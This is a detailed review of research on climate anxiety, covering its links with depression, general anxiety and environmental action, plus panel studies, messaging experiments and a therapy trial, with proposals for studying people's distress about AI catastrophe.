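Two reviews pool the results. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions*, combined studies of young adults, most of them university students. Leiva-Bianchi, Ahumada-Méndez and colleagues (2026), in *The psychosocial impact of climate change*, reviewed nine earlier reviews and ran their own calculations on studies from the three best. The two reviews may share some studies, so they may not be fully independent.

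| What goes together | Review | Studies | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-anxiety and depression | Rana and colleagues | 21 | 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.57 |
| Eco-anxiety and general anxiety | Rana and colleagues | 33 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Eco-anxiety and stress | Rana and colleagues | 10 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.55 |
| Climate anxiety and depression | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
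| Climate worry and depression | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 8 | 0.22 | −0.21 to 0.64 |
| Climate worry and general anxiety | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.61 |
| Climate worry and pro-environmental behaviour | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 3 | 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.71 |

A correlation of 0.3 is modest. Its square is 0.09, which means that differences in climate anxiety account for about 9% of the variation in depression. If we split students at the median on both measures, and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 60% of the more climate-anxious half will also be in the more depressed half, compared with 40% of the less anxious half.

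The prediction interval is the range in which the true correlation should lie in 95% of comparable populations. For eco-anxiety and depression, it runs from just below zero to 0.57, so a new survey of students might find a strong link or none. In both reviews, over 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Rana and colleagues looked for study characteristics that might explain the variation and found none. When they dropped seven outlying studies, the interval for depression narrowed to between 0.18 and 0.34, as expected when the most divergent results are removed.

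Rana and colleagues also found signs that small studies with weak results on depression had gone unpublished. When they used a standard method to fill in eight such studies, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The correction is a guess about unseen studies, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on 0.29.

### How general anxiety could produce the link

People who worry about everything will score high on both a climate anxiety scale and a depression scale, even if the climate has nothing to do with their depression. If general anxiety is the only thing that connects the two scores, the correlation between them should roughly equal the product of their correlations with general anxiety.

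Başar Gökcen, Işın and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-anxiety's dual role in adherence to the Mediterranean and DASH diets*, supply figures for trying this out. Among 1,028 Turkish adults, eco-anxiety correlated at 0.545 with general anxiety, and general anxiety correlated at 0.824 with depression. General anxiety alone would therefore produce a correlation between eco-anxiety and depression of

0.545 × 0.824 ≈ 0.45.

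The actual figure was 0.52. Among people with the same level of general anxiety, a correlation of only about 0.16 would remain.

The overlapping wording of the scales adds to the problem. Rana and colleagues used the affective items of the Hogg scale, including the two it shares with the GAD-2 anxiety screen, so someone who often feels nervous may report the same nervousness twice, once about the environment and once about life in general.

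*Anger as a Bridge* (Pinho and Varsori, 2026) controlled for general anxiety in a representative sample of 3,300 Portuguese adults. Each half of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale correlated at about 0.45 with negative feelings such as distress. In a model that also included two measures of general anxiety, the halves had coefficients of 0.11 and 0.14, against 0.26 and 0.32 for general anxiety. The link with climate anxiety therefore remained but was much smaller. Controlling for general anxiety can also hide some of the harm, because fear about the climate may itself make people more anxious in general.

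Oddly, when Pinho and Varsori controlled for general anxiety, people who reported more trouble sleeping and concentrating because of climate change were more satisfied with their lives. They doubt that the trouble is beneficial, and suggest that the result may reflect engagement or a measurement problem. One possible problem is acquiescence, since people who tend to agree with survey statements will report both nightmares and satisfaction with their lives.

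### The link with action

*Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues, 2022) is the widest comparison, with a survey of 12,246 people in 32 countries. Climate anxiety was linked to lower well-being in 31 countries, to more pro-environmental behaviour (acts intended to reduce environmental harm) in 24, and to more environmental activism in only 12. The links with action were stronger in wealthier and more individualistic countries, perhaps because people there have more consumption to cut or face less risk when they protest.

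These counts depend partly on sample size. The average country had about 380 respondents, and in a sample that small, a correlation below about 0.10 is usually not statistically significant. Activism may well have had a weak link with anxiety in many of the other 20 countries. Activism is also rare, which makes its links with anxiety harder to detect. But the samples were equally small for well-being, and its link with anxiety appeared in almost every country.

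In single-country studies, activism looks more closely tied to anxiety. In *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, a Canadian study of 327 adults, climate anxiety correlated at 0.46 with collective action and only 0.13 with individual action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, which used two national surveys in Britain, found that anxiety was associated with both activism and private choices such as diet and travel.

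In the United States, Climate Advocacy Lab's *Is distress about climate change associated with climate action?* reports that 56% of people with at least one feature of climate distress had joined or would join a campaign to persuade politicians to act, compared with 19% of people with none. For non-violent civil disobedience, the figures were 35% and 9%. These figures mostly reflect stated willingness rather than past participation. *Climate change psychological distress is associated with increased collective climate action* reports that the link between distress and action in the United States remains after controlling for several other influences on environmental behaviour.

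### A scale that asks about behaviour twice

The link between climate anxiety and action sometimes comes largely from the questionnaire. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* (Küplen, Somogyi and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 435 students at Colorado State University. They completed all 22 items of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, including six on behaviour that most researchers leave out. They also ticked which of five kinds of climate action they had taken, such as saving energy, eating less meat or joining a protest.

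Only the six behaviour items predicted the number of kinds ticked. A student who scored five points higher on these items (range 6 to 30) reported about 27% more kinds of action. But one of the six items is "I try to reduce my behaviors that contribute to climate change", and others are about recycling and saving energy. A student who says she tries to save energy will naturally also tick "energy and water efficiency". This shows that her answers are consistent, but we learn very little from it about anxiety. Küplen and colleagues accept that such students are "by definition" more likely to report action, but still call behavioural engagement the active ingredient.

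The circularity also weakens their negative result. They held the behaviour items constant and concluded that distress has little independent connection with action. But if anxiety moves students to act by first making them try to cut their emissions, comparing only students who try equally hard removes most of that effect. In an alternative version of the model, the items on distressing thoughts and emotions did predict slightly more action. A fairer test would leave out the behaviour items and see whether the items on distress and impairment predict action.

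### Does anxiety paralyse people?

Eco-paralysis is a state in which people respond passively to environmental threats because they feel hopeless and powerless. *Decoding the Public's Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* mentions a study in which people with more climate anxiety did less for the environment, but most of the correlations above between climate anxiety and action are positive.

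Defenders of the paralysis hypothesis can reply that the relationship is a curve. People who feel no anxiety have no reason to act, moderately anxious people do the most, and very anxious people are too overwhelmed to do much. An ordinary correlation could easily miss this. Imagine 100 people:

- 60 with low anxiety, who have each taken one kind of action;
- 30 with moderate anxiety, who have each taken three;
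- 10 with high anxiety, who have each taken one.

If we score their anxiety as 1, 2 or 3, it correlates with action at about 0.49. A newspaper could report that anxiety is associated with action, even though the ten most anxious people do no more than the calm ones.

The existing studies can hardly test this, because they include so few very anxious people. In the Colorado sample, scores for distressing thoughts and emotions averaged about 11 on a scale from 8 to 40, and nobody scored above 26. If action drops at a score of 30, this sample couldn't show it. Researchers would have to recruit people with severe distress, for instance through clinics, and decide in advance what drop in action would count as paralysis.

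*Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) reports two German studies with 339 and 313 adults. Worry was associated with more pro-environmental behaviour but not with well-being, while hopelessness was associated with lower well-being but not with behaviour. These results don't support the idea that hopelessness, rather than anxiety, stops people from acting, though samples of this size could miss a small effect.

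Anxiety might also have opposing effects on action. Başar Gökcen and colleagues found that eco-anxious Turks followed a Mediterranean diet, which is fairly sustainable, slightly more closely than others did. But eco-anxious people were also more depressed, and depressed people followed the diet less closely. These effects would partly cancel out, which fits the tiny overall correlation of 0.08. This is a weak test of whether anxiety paralyzes people, though, because people also choose the diet for heart health, and depression can make people less willing to cook whether or not they are eco-anxious.

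Evidence is mixed on whether people who feel able to make a difference are less anxious. *Scoping review*, on climate anxiety in children and young adults, reports three studies in which people with more climate hope or sense of agency were more anxious, and two in which pessimists or people with little confidence in their own abilities were more anxious. People who think they can do something may also feel more responsible for doing it, which could explain the first three results.

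### Anger

Rana and colleagues report that eco-anger, which has a better reputation than eco-anxiety, was consistently associated with more pro-environmental behaviour, and they suggest that it may turn distress into action and ease helplessness. But they name only two studies for the link with behaviour, and every study of eco-anger in their review measured it with questions written for that study. There were too few results to pool.

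Pinho and Varsori seem to contradict this. In their Portuguese sample, angrier people were more climate-anxious, and anger statistically accounted for part of the link between climate anxiety and lower life satisfaction. But they added "anger" to a general list of emotions, so anger at a landlord would have counted the same as anger at an oil company. The two findings could both be true, because anger at a government that delays climate policy may lead people to protest, while being angry most of the time makes life worse. Questions about eco-anger also need to specify its target, since some of the anger in the Finnish survey described earlier was at climate policy itself.

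### Collective action as a buffer

The most encouraging result in this literature comes from *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Of these, 79% were women, 66% were white and just over half were graduate students. The students completed the two distress subscales of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and standard questionnaires for depression and generalised anxiety. On the depression questionnaire, 29% scored high enough for probable depression. The students also reported what they did about climate change, alone and with others, and answered open questions about their worries.

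According to *Exploring eco-anxiety among women amid climate-induced heat*, a later review, both subscales were associated with symptoms of generalised anxiety, but only functional impairment was associated with symptoms of depression. Schwartz and colleagues tested whether action changed these links. Distressing thoughts and emotions about the climate were less strongly linked with depression among students who took more collective action, but individual action made no such difference.

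Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose that among students who never campaign, the calm ones average 6 on the depression questionnaire and the climate-anxious ones 10, while among campaigners the averages are 7 and 8. Climate anxiety is associated with four extra points among students who never campaign and one among campaigners, and this difference is the buffer. In this example, calm campaigners are slightly more depressed than calm students who never campaign. Public Health Post's *Do More, Worry Less* makes a different claim, that activists had fewer symptoms of depression.

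The study was small for this purpose. With 284 students split into two equal groups, the correlations would have to differ by roughly 0.23 to be statistically significant. A link of 0.3 among inactive students would have to fall to about 0.07 among active ones, so the study could reliably detect only a nearly complete buffer. Two subscales, two sets of symptoms and two kinds of action also give eight combinations in which a buffer could have appeared, and the finding concerns one of them.

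Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, thinks that being with others explains the effect. Students who act together "discuss and process" their feelings with like-minded people, she told Medical Xpress (2022), and so feel less isolated. In Ohio State University's *A balancing act* (2024), she adds that people may gain hope and confidence, particularly if they see their actions having an impact, but also warns of burnout. If being with others is what helps, a group unrelated to climate, such as a choir, might help as much as a campaign. Comparing campaigners with people who do no group activity can't test whether it would.

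Depression may also keep people out of groups. Inés, the nursing student, may stay well because of her Saturdays with the river group, but she would probably stop going if she became depressed. A researcher who surveyed the group the following month would then find only the members who were coping. This could produce the whole interaction even if the group helped no one. In Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, Benoit said that some students felt "kind of paralyzed" and did nothing, or only recycled. Lowe said in the same article that collective activism could become a form of treatment, which goes well beyond what a single survey can support. Causes may also run both ways, as *Disentangling climate worry and psychological distress* (2026) found for climate beliefs and distress in a British panel study.

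Nobody seems to have repeated the interaction test in a larger sample. Later studies compare activists with other people, and their results are mixed. In the first survey from *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026), 151 young British activists and volunteers reported higher well-being than 90 other young people, but also more climate distress and impairment. The two groups had similar levels of depression and anxiety symptoms. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that more engaged activists had more confidence in their abilities but worried more about the climate and had poorer mental health. Both results are compatible with a buffering effect, because activists could be worse off on average even if their climate anxiety affected them less. But the results make it hard to recommend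 activism as a way to feel less anxious.

### An equivalent study of distress about AI

A study of people worried about AI catastrophe should measure distress with questions that don't mention behaviour, such as the ten reworded Hogg items, and record action separately. It should also include full questionnaires for general anxiety and depression. If fear of AI no longer predicts depression among people with equal general anxiety, the fear may just be another thing anxious people worry about.

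The list of actions would have to suit AI. Marek, the illustration student, might cancel his chatbot subscription alone or join classmates at a protest outside an AI company. An engineer might turn down a job. Researchers should ask how often people did each of these in the past six months, and measure willingness separately. They should also ask whether people think their actions make any difference, since most people may have few options. Reading about AI risk needs its own question because it could be careful inquiry or a compulsion, and counting it as "action" could make distress seem to lead to more action than it does.

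To test whether campaigning protects frightened people from depression, researchers should also ask about membership of other groups, such as choirs, churches and football teams. If frightened people in a football team are as well protected as those in a campaign, company is probably what helps. Researchers should also survey people who have left a campaign and ask why they left, or they will miss those who burned out.

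The sample would have to be much larger than 284. If fear of AI correlates with depression at 0.3 among people who take no collective action and at 0.15 among campaigners, researchers would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably have to recruit the campaigners through the campaigns' own mailing lists, which are likely to miss members who have become too unwell to read the emails.

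## Studies that follow the same people over time

A single survey can show that climate-anxious people do somewhat more about the climate, but not whether the anxiety came first. Some researchers have therefore surveyed the same people several times, over periods from two weeks to eight years. Their results weakly support the idea that climate anxiety moves people to act, and give almost no support to the common advice that acting will make them less anxious.

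### Two people over three months

Suppose Ruth and Tom rate their climate anxiety from 0 to 10 at the end of each month and count the actions they took on climate that month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's anxiety | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruth's actions | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Tom's anxiety | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's actions | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The simplest way to look for an effect is to pair each month's anxiety with the next month's actions. Ruth's pairs are 7 and 7, then 9 and 5, and Tom's are 1 and 3, then 3 and 1. The correlation across the four pairs is positive (0.71) only because Ruth is always more anxious and more active than Tom, so it isn't evidence that anxiety leads to action. Both of them did less than usual in month 3, after an unusually anxious month, and more than usual in month 2, after a calmer one.

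The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model separates "anxious people act more" from "a person acts more after an anxious month". It splits each score into the person's usual level (the random intercept) and that month's departure from it, then relates the departures to one another:

action this month = *a* × action last month + *b* × anxiety last month + other influences

anxiety this month = *c* × anxiety last month + *d* × action last month + other influences

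*b* should be positive if anxiety motivates people, and *d* should be negative if action relieves anxiety. The model needs at least three waves, or rounds of questions, because two scores aren't enough to distinguish a person's usual level from a temporary change.

The model still leaves several possibilities open:

- A heatwave in month 2 might frighten Ruth at once and lead her to insulate her loft in month 3, though she would have done so without the fear.
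- Tom's anxiety might send him to a march the same weekend, too soon for monthly surveys to show which came first.
- Years of anxiety might have made Ruth the active person she is. The model treats that as part of her usual level, so it doesn't count as an effect.
- Anxiety might spur some people on and paralyse others, giving an average effect of zero.

### Does anxiety lead to action?

In a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, McLean (2024) applied this model to five monthly surveys of 700 Australian and New Zealand adults. The surveys included the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and questions about pro-environmental behaviour. People did not do significantly more for the environment after a month of higher anxiety, nor were they significantly less anxious after a month of doing more. McLean concludes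 that climate anxiety is unlikely to increase or deter such behaviour.

That conclusion is a little too strong for this sample, because its anxiety levels were very low. People who almost always answer "never" show little change in anxiety to model, and they have almost no anxiety for action to relieve. Too few participants had severe anxiety for the study to show whether it paralyses people.

A German study that surveyed 1,355 people twice, six months apart, reached a different result. It controlled for how much they valued nature and the welfare of others. People with more climate anxiety at first were doing slightly more for the environment by the second survey, and people who did more at first were slightly more anxious by then. McLean describes a smaller French study by Pavani and colleagues, in which 167 adults answered a survey twice, a month apart. Eco-anxiety also predicted later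 environmental behaviour in that study, especially among people who were doing little at the start.

The disagreement with McLean could come from having only two waves. Both of these studies allowed for people's earlier behaviour, but one measurement of behaviour is an imperfect guide to how active someone usually is. Suppose anxiety and behaviour have no effect on each other at all. People's usual levels of the two correlate at 0.4, and each score correlates at 0.7 with the same person's score six months later, because answers vary from one occasion to the next. Anxiety and behaviour will then correlate at 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, whether researchers measure them on the same day or six months apart. Among people with the same earlier behaviour score, the standardised link between earlier anxiety and later behaviour is

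(0.28 − 0.28 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.09.

The link from earlier behaviour to later anxiety is also 0.09. So we would find two weak, positive effects, as in Germany, even though neither anxiety nor behaviour affects the other. Controlling for values would reduce these false effects, but would remove them only if values fully explained why anxious people tend to be more active.

The German result could also be real. Someone who becomes anxious in January may take until June to sell her car or join a local group, and a model that only tests for effects one month later would miss the change. A weak effect is also easier to detect among 1,355 people than among 700. Three or more surveys at six-month intervals would help decide between these explanations.

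Becht, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling anxious and being engaged in a warming world*, tested whether high climate anxiety paralyses adolescents. They combined three studies with 2,211 participants, some of whom they followed over time, and compared a straight-line relationship between anxiety and environmental behaviour with a curve in which behaviour falls at high anxiety. In the first study the data favoured the curve by about 19 to 1, but in the other two they mostly favoured the straight line, by between 7 and 13 to 1. Anxiety levels were low to moderate, so these results may not show how the most anxious adolescents behave. Whether the adolescents thought the worst effects of climate change were still preventable affected how strongly anxiety was linked to activism, but not how strongly it was linked to private behaviour such as recycling.

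Some kinds of eco-anxiety may be more closely linked to action than others. Hogg, Stanley and colleagues (2024) surveyed 476 Australians for *Clarifying the nature of the association between eco-anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental behaviour*. People who ruminated more, or felt more anxious about their own impact on the planet, did more for the environment. Fear and disruption to daily life were instead linked to poorer mental health. Among 161 people followed for two weeks, rumination and anxiety about personal impact seemed to precede the fear and disruption. If that holds up, the kinds of eco-anxiety linked to action may also make people feel worse. The evidence is preliminary, and the link with behaviour comes only from the survey of 476 people.

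*Eco-anxiety and environmentally friendly consumption in young adults* (2026) describes a Lithuanian study of whether hope and coping explain the link between anxiety and behaviour. In the first wave, 455 people aged 18 to 35 gave usable answers, and the researchers planned a second wave for early 2026. They expect anxiety to predict behaviour over time but report no results yet. Their main question will be hard to answer with only two waves. To show that anxiety changes how people cope, and that coping then changes what they buy, researchers would ideally measure anxiety, then coping, then purchases, on three separate occasions.

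### Anger, and what follows anxiety

Emotions can change within hours, so some researchers ask about them daily. In *When eco-anger (but not eco-anxiety nor eco-sadness) makes you change!*, Contreras, Blanchard and colleagues asked 102 Belgian adults every evening for 60 days how anxious, angry and sad they had felt about climate change. Participants also rated how motivated they had felt to act in an environmentally friendly way, and how much they had done so. After reporting more anger than usual one evening, people reported stronger motivation and more environmentally friendly behaviour the next day. Higher anxiety or sadness was not followed by these increases. People also reported more anger the day after they had behaved in a more environmentally friendly way.

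The study had no hypothesis about which emotion would matter, and its eight daily questions allow 56 links from one question to another the next day. About three of those would reach statistical significance by chance. Participants also judged their own behaviour, and someone still annoyed about climate policy may give herself more credit for the same recycling. The result is a good reason to test anger again, this time by counting specific acts.

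Ng and colleagues tracked 11 emotions from Pihkala's taxonomy and found a different pattern over longer gaps. They analysed answers from 3,936 American adults who completed at least two of five surveys, spaced seven weeks apart, between July 2024 and early 2025. Anger was followed by slightly less determination, and fear and hope by slightly more. Perhaps anger pushes people to act for a day but wears them down over several weeks. The results may also differ because this study measured determination and not behaviour.

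Anxiety preceded changes in eight of the other ten emotions, more than any other emotion did, so Ng and colleagues suggest it as a possible target for interventions. But the changes were tiny. When people were one point more anxious than usual on a 0-to-6 scale, they were about 0.07 points more afraid and 0.04 points less hopeful seven weeks later. With links this small, a therapist who eased a client's anxiety could not expect much change in the client's other emotions.

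Ng and colleagues also found that people who felt an emotion more than usual in one survey tended to feel it less than usual in the next. This may be simple arithmetic, because they compared each answer with the person's own average. If someone answered only twice and was above her average the first time, she had to be below it the second. With as many answers per person as this study had, random variation alone would produce a coefficient of roughly −0.4, and the actual coefficients were between −0.34 and −0.40. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes negative values likely, but still suggest that the pattern reflects people regulating their climate emotions.

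### Concern about the climate and later mental health

The best evidence on whether concern about the climate harms mental health comes from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which has followed people born in the west of England in the early 1990s. Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025) used data on 5,146 of these people in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* Other researchers reviewed the study plan before the team had seen the mental health results. Participants said how concerned they were about climate change at about age 30, then completed questionnaires on well-being at 31 and on depression and anxiety at 32.

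On a depression scale from 0 to 30, the least concerned participants averaged 8.3, the somewhat concerned 8.0 and the very concerned 8.6. After Major-Smith and colleagues controlled for earlier mental health, personality, income and family background, concern had almost no relation to any of the three outcomes. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more on the depression scale, so it may have missed a smaller effect. Only about 420 participants answered every question, and the main analysis used statistical estimates for the missing answers. Analysing only the participants with complete answers gave similar but much less precise results.

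Major-Smith and colleagues controlled for earlier mental health but did not test the reverse possibility, that poor mental health makes people more concerned about the climate. Before any adjustment, the very concerned scored only 0.3 points higher on depression than the least concerned, which suggests that any effect in either direction is small, unless two effects cancel out. This may not hold for severe climate anxiety, because the study measured ordinary concern, which 88% of participants felt to some degree. The British panel study mentioned earlier did find influence in both directions, but between distress and climate beliefs rather than climate concern.

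Taking climate action did not protect concerned people from depression either. Among the very concerned, those who had taken none of 17 climate actions had a predicted depression score of 7.5, compared with 9.7 for those who had taken 15. The difference is too uncertain to show that action is harmful, but there is no sign that it helped. These were individual actions such as flying less, so the result doesn't test the earlier finding that collective action might protect students from depression.

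In another study, 204 adults in northern Spain answered questions on a phone app every two weeks, most of them at least 20 times. Dolan (2024) reports in *Climate anxiety and generalized anxiety are distinct, new research shows* that people who were more anxious about the climate were not generally more anxious, and that the two kinds of anxiety did not rise and fall together in the same person. Sleep, diet and exercise did not vary with climate anxiety either. People reported drinking more alcohol in periods when they were more anxious about the climate, but this result did not hold up in every analysis.

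The lead researcher, Marc Williams, thinks other studies may find a link because of the questions they ask. His team asked only how anxious people felt about climate change, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most scales also ask whether the anxiety disrupts people's lives, and someone with an anxiety disorder may report disruption whatever its cause. Wording may also have affected the Belgian diary study. Its participants were more anxious in general on days when they were more anxious about the climate, but they rated the same word, "anxious", twice in one evening. The Spanish participants were aged 44 to 70, so the result may not hold for the young people in most climate anxiety research.

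In the eight-year study *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents*, Sciberras and Fernando (2022) found that climate worry can go with engagement in society but also with greater depression. This association does not show that the worry caused the depression.

### What is left of the two claims

| Study | Timing | After more anxiety | After more action |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | Five surveys, a month apart | No clear change in action | No clear change in anxiety |
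| German panel | Two surveys, six months apart | Slightly more action | Slightly more anxiety |
| Contreras and colleagues | Every day for 60 days | No clear change in action, but more after anger | More anger |

There is fairly good evidence that anxious people are more likely to act, but much weaker evidence that becoming more anxious would lead people to act more. Any effect on the average person is probably small, and anger may matter more. These studies therefore offer little support for campaigns that try to change people's habits by frightening them. Experiments are a better test of that strategy because researchers can change how people feel and observe what they do next.

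The claim that action relieves anxiety has less support, because none of these studies found relief and the German one found the opposite. Talking may not bring relief either. For *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, Chan, Tam and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the United States and China twice. More anxious people later talked about climate change more, and people who talked about it more were later more anxious. Stable differences between people could also produce this pattern, but the finding is a reason to check whether groups that meet to discuss climate fears calm their members.

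These findings don't rule out that action could help someone like Caroline Wiese, whose panic lasted for days. The samples included few people with such severe distress, and the behaviour results don't distinguish joining a campaign from recycling at home. According to McLean, mental health specialists routinely recommend pro-environmental behaviour to treat overwhelming anxiety. Specialists could still suggest a campaign to a client who wants company or a sense of purpose, but they shouldn't promise that it will make the client less afraid.

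### Following fear of AI through the news

Researchers who study AI doom distress will have to measure it more often than once a month, because the news can change a lot within days. Suppose Marek, the illustration student, reads Jacob Coxon's warning on 8 September 2026, becomes much more afraid, and cancels his chatbot subscription the next day. If the extra fear halves every three days, about 79% of it remains after one day, 20% after a week and 0.1% after thirty days. If researchers surveyed him only on 1 September and 1 October, he would seem about as afraid as usual both times, and they would not see that fear made him cancel.

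The three-day figure is invented, and finding the real one would be a good first use of a daily diary. The diary would need questions about the current day, since a scale that covers the past two weeks makes the order of events unclear. It should also measure anger separately from fear, in case anger is what leads people to act.

Big news complicates daily surveys because it reaches nearly everyone at once. If a warning frightens people on Tuesday and tells them where to find a petition, many will sign on Wednesday. Fear will seem to have made them sign, even though some would have signed calmly. Researchers should therefore ask what people have read or watched and compare, on the same day, those who saw the news with those who did not. This comparison is still imperfect because frightened people may seek out such news.

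Hardly anyone will answer questions every evening for a year. The Belgian participants received €50 and completed 92% of their surveys over two months. Ng and colleagues paid $1 for the first survey and $2 for each later one, and only 1,150 of the original 6,000 people completed the fifth. The studies also differed in other ways, but long studies clearly lose people, and those most frightened of AI may be among the first to leave.

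One solution is to ask each person daily for two weeks out of every eight. With four groups starting two weeks apart, one group would be answering daily whenever something happened, and most of its members would have recorded how they felt beforehand. A fifth group should answer only at the beginning and end of the year, because a nightly question about human extinction might itself keep people frightened. The study would need to run for a full year, since a student who is frightened in September may not change her degree until the following summer.

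## Experiments with messages and trials of treatment

Panel studies leave it unclear whether anxiety itself makes people act, and experiments are a better test. In the largest experiment, a frightening message made people more willing to share climate information but less willing to do tedious work for the climate. A small trial of therapy suggests that therapists can relieve climate distress without disputing the threat. This is encouraging for treating distress about AI, because therapists are rarely in a position to dispute the threat from AI.

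### Gloomy and hopeful messages

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead.

People assigned to the gloomy message first rated how anxious, scared, hopeful or guilty they felt about climate change. They then saw pictures and read that it was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime. Afterwards they rated their feelings again.

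Everyone then said whether they would share a post about cutting food emissions by eating less meat and dairy. Those who had read the gloomy message were 12.1% more willing to share the post than the control group, the largest increase of the 11 interventions.

The last task took more effort. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47 but not 74. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. People who had read the gloomy message finished fewer pages than the control group.

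Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may make planting a tree seem futile. But three other interventions also reduced tree planting. One was a flier inviting people to join in and work together, followed by 15 questions, which seems unlikely to make anyone despair. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while five other messages seemed to increase tree planting. The adjustment is rough, because careful people probably read more slowly and also finish more pages.

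The gloomy message also lowered support for climate policy among people who were not already fairly convinced about climate change. So it may be a poor way to win over doubters, even if it gets believers to post more.

A more hopeful message in the same experiment described successes such as the restoration of the ozone layer, and protests that pushed five American governors into building a charging network for electric cars. It increased support for climate policy but not tree planting. In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 adolescents aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three videos, each under two minutes long. The same teenager appeared in all three, but was keen to act in one, defeatist in another, and talking about something else in the third. The researchers found that such videos could increase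 hope and a sense of agency, but a single viewing did not directly affect anxiety or intentions to act.

Academics could not accurately forecast how Vlasceanu and colleagues' interventions would affect tree planting among Americans. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a report on a later tournament of this kind, found that feedback about people's carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote footprint calculators. These findings are a good reason to test therapists' advice in trials too, even when it sounds sensible.

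People might also be more likely to share a warning about AI than to do something that takes more effort. Someone frightened by Jacob Coxon's warning might forward it to twenty friends but never write to a politician. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read his warning or a text of equal length on another subject, then inviting them to write a letter in their own words. They should count letters again a month later, because many people will not decide what to do within ten minutes.

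### Why a few minutes of fear is not chronic distress

Each intervention in the tournament was meant to take no more than about five minutes, and the researchers measured its effects straight afterwards. A fifteen-minute survey cannot show what happens over months of distress, when people may lose sleep and fall behind at work, or may get used to the fear and find others who share it.

The gloomy message also contained information, so some people may have become more willing to share climate posts because they had learned something, not because they were afraid. The experiment measured the effect of the whole message and can't isolate the effect of fear.

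Trials of treatment can test both whether a treatment helps and whether the distress was useful. Researchers recruit people who are already distressed, treat a random half of them, and see whether the treated half then does less for the environment than the rest. If distress keeps people active, relieving it should make them less active. Researchers can't ethically test this by keeping people frightened for a year.

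### The Swedish trial

Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 people aged 23 to 73 and randomly assigned half to eight weeks of online cognitive behavioural therapy and half to a waiting list. This therapy helps people change patterns of thought and behaviour that keep them unwell.

Participants worked through texts and exercises chosen partly to suit their symptoms and wishes, and a therapist sent them written feedback every week. The therapists were five supervised psychology students who had finished their clinical training. Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* that the material deliberately did not question the reality or scale of the climate crisis. It treated painful feelings as valid, taught ways of coping with them, and encouraged people to act on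 their values.

| Outcome after eight weeks | Treated group compared with waiting list |
|---|---|
| Depression | Lower by 0.87 standard deviations |
| Stress | Lower by 0.76 |
| Climate distress | Lower by 0.79 |
| Quality of life | Higher by 0.79 |
| Anxiety, insomnia, alcohol use | No significant difference |
| Pro-environmental behaviour | No significant difference |

These are large improvements. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.79 means that the average treated person was less distressed about the climate than about 79% of people on the waiting list. General anxiety did not clearly improve, which is surprising because most people would expect such a treatment to reduce it. However, a trial this small could have failed to detect a benefit of ordinary size.

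A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they aren't being treated and don't get a weekly message from someone who takes an interest in them. The trial therefore can't show that the climate material mattered, and ordinary therapy for depression might have worked just as well. A trial for people distressed about AI should include a group who receive ordinary therapy for worry. If that group improves as much as people who receive a version written for distress about AI, therapists don't need the special version.

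Lindhe and colleagues conclude that the treatment reduced distress without reducing pro-environmental behaviour. The trial was too small to show this. One of the reviews discussed earlier found an average correlation of 0.30 between climate worry and such behaviour. Suppose that the whole correlation exists because distress makes people act. Lowering distress by 0.79 standard deviations should then lower behaviour by about

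0.30 × 0.79 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations.

With 30 people in each group, a trial would detect a difference of that size only about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 280 people in each group.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Lindhe and colleagues interviewed nine participants, four from the treated group and five who had received the therapy after waiting. One turned down some volunteer work to keep her commitment "at a reasonable level". Another had long wanted to join climate activists and finally did so. She said she no longer felt a "doomsday panic" but something more like "sober concern". That sounds like what Caroline Wiese wanted from treatment, which was to function without caring less.

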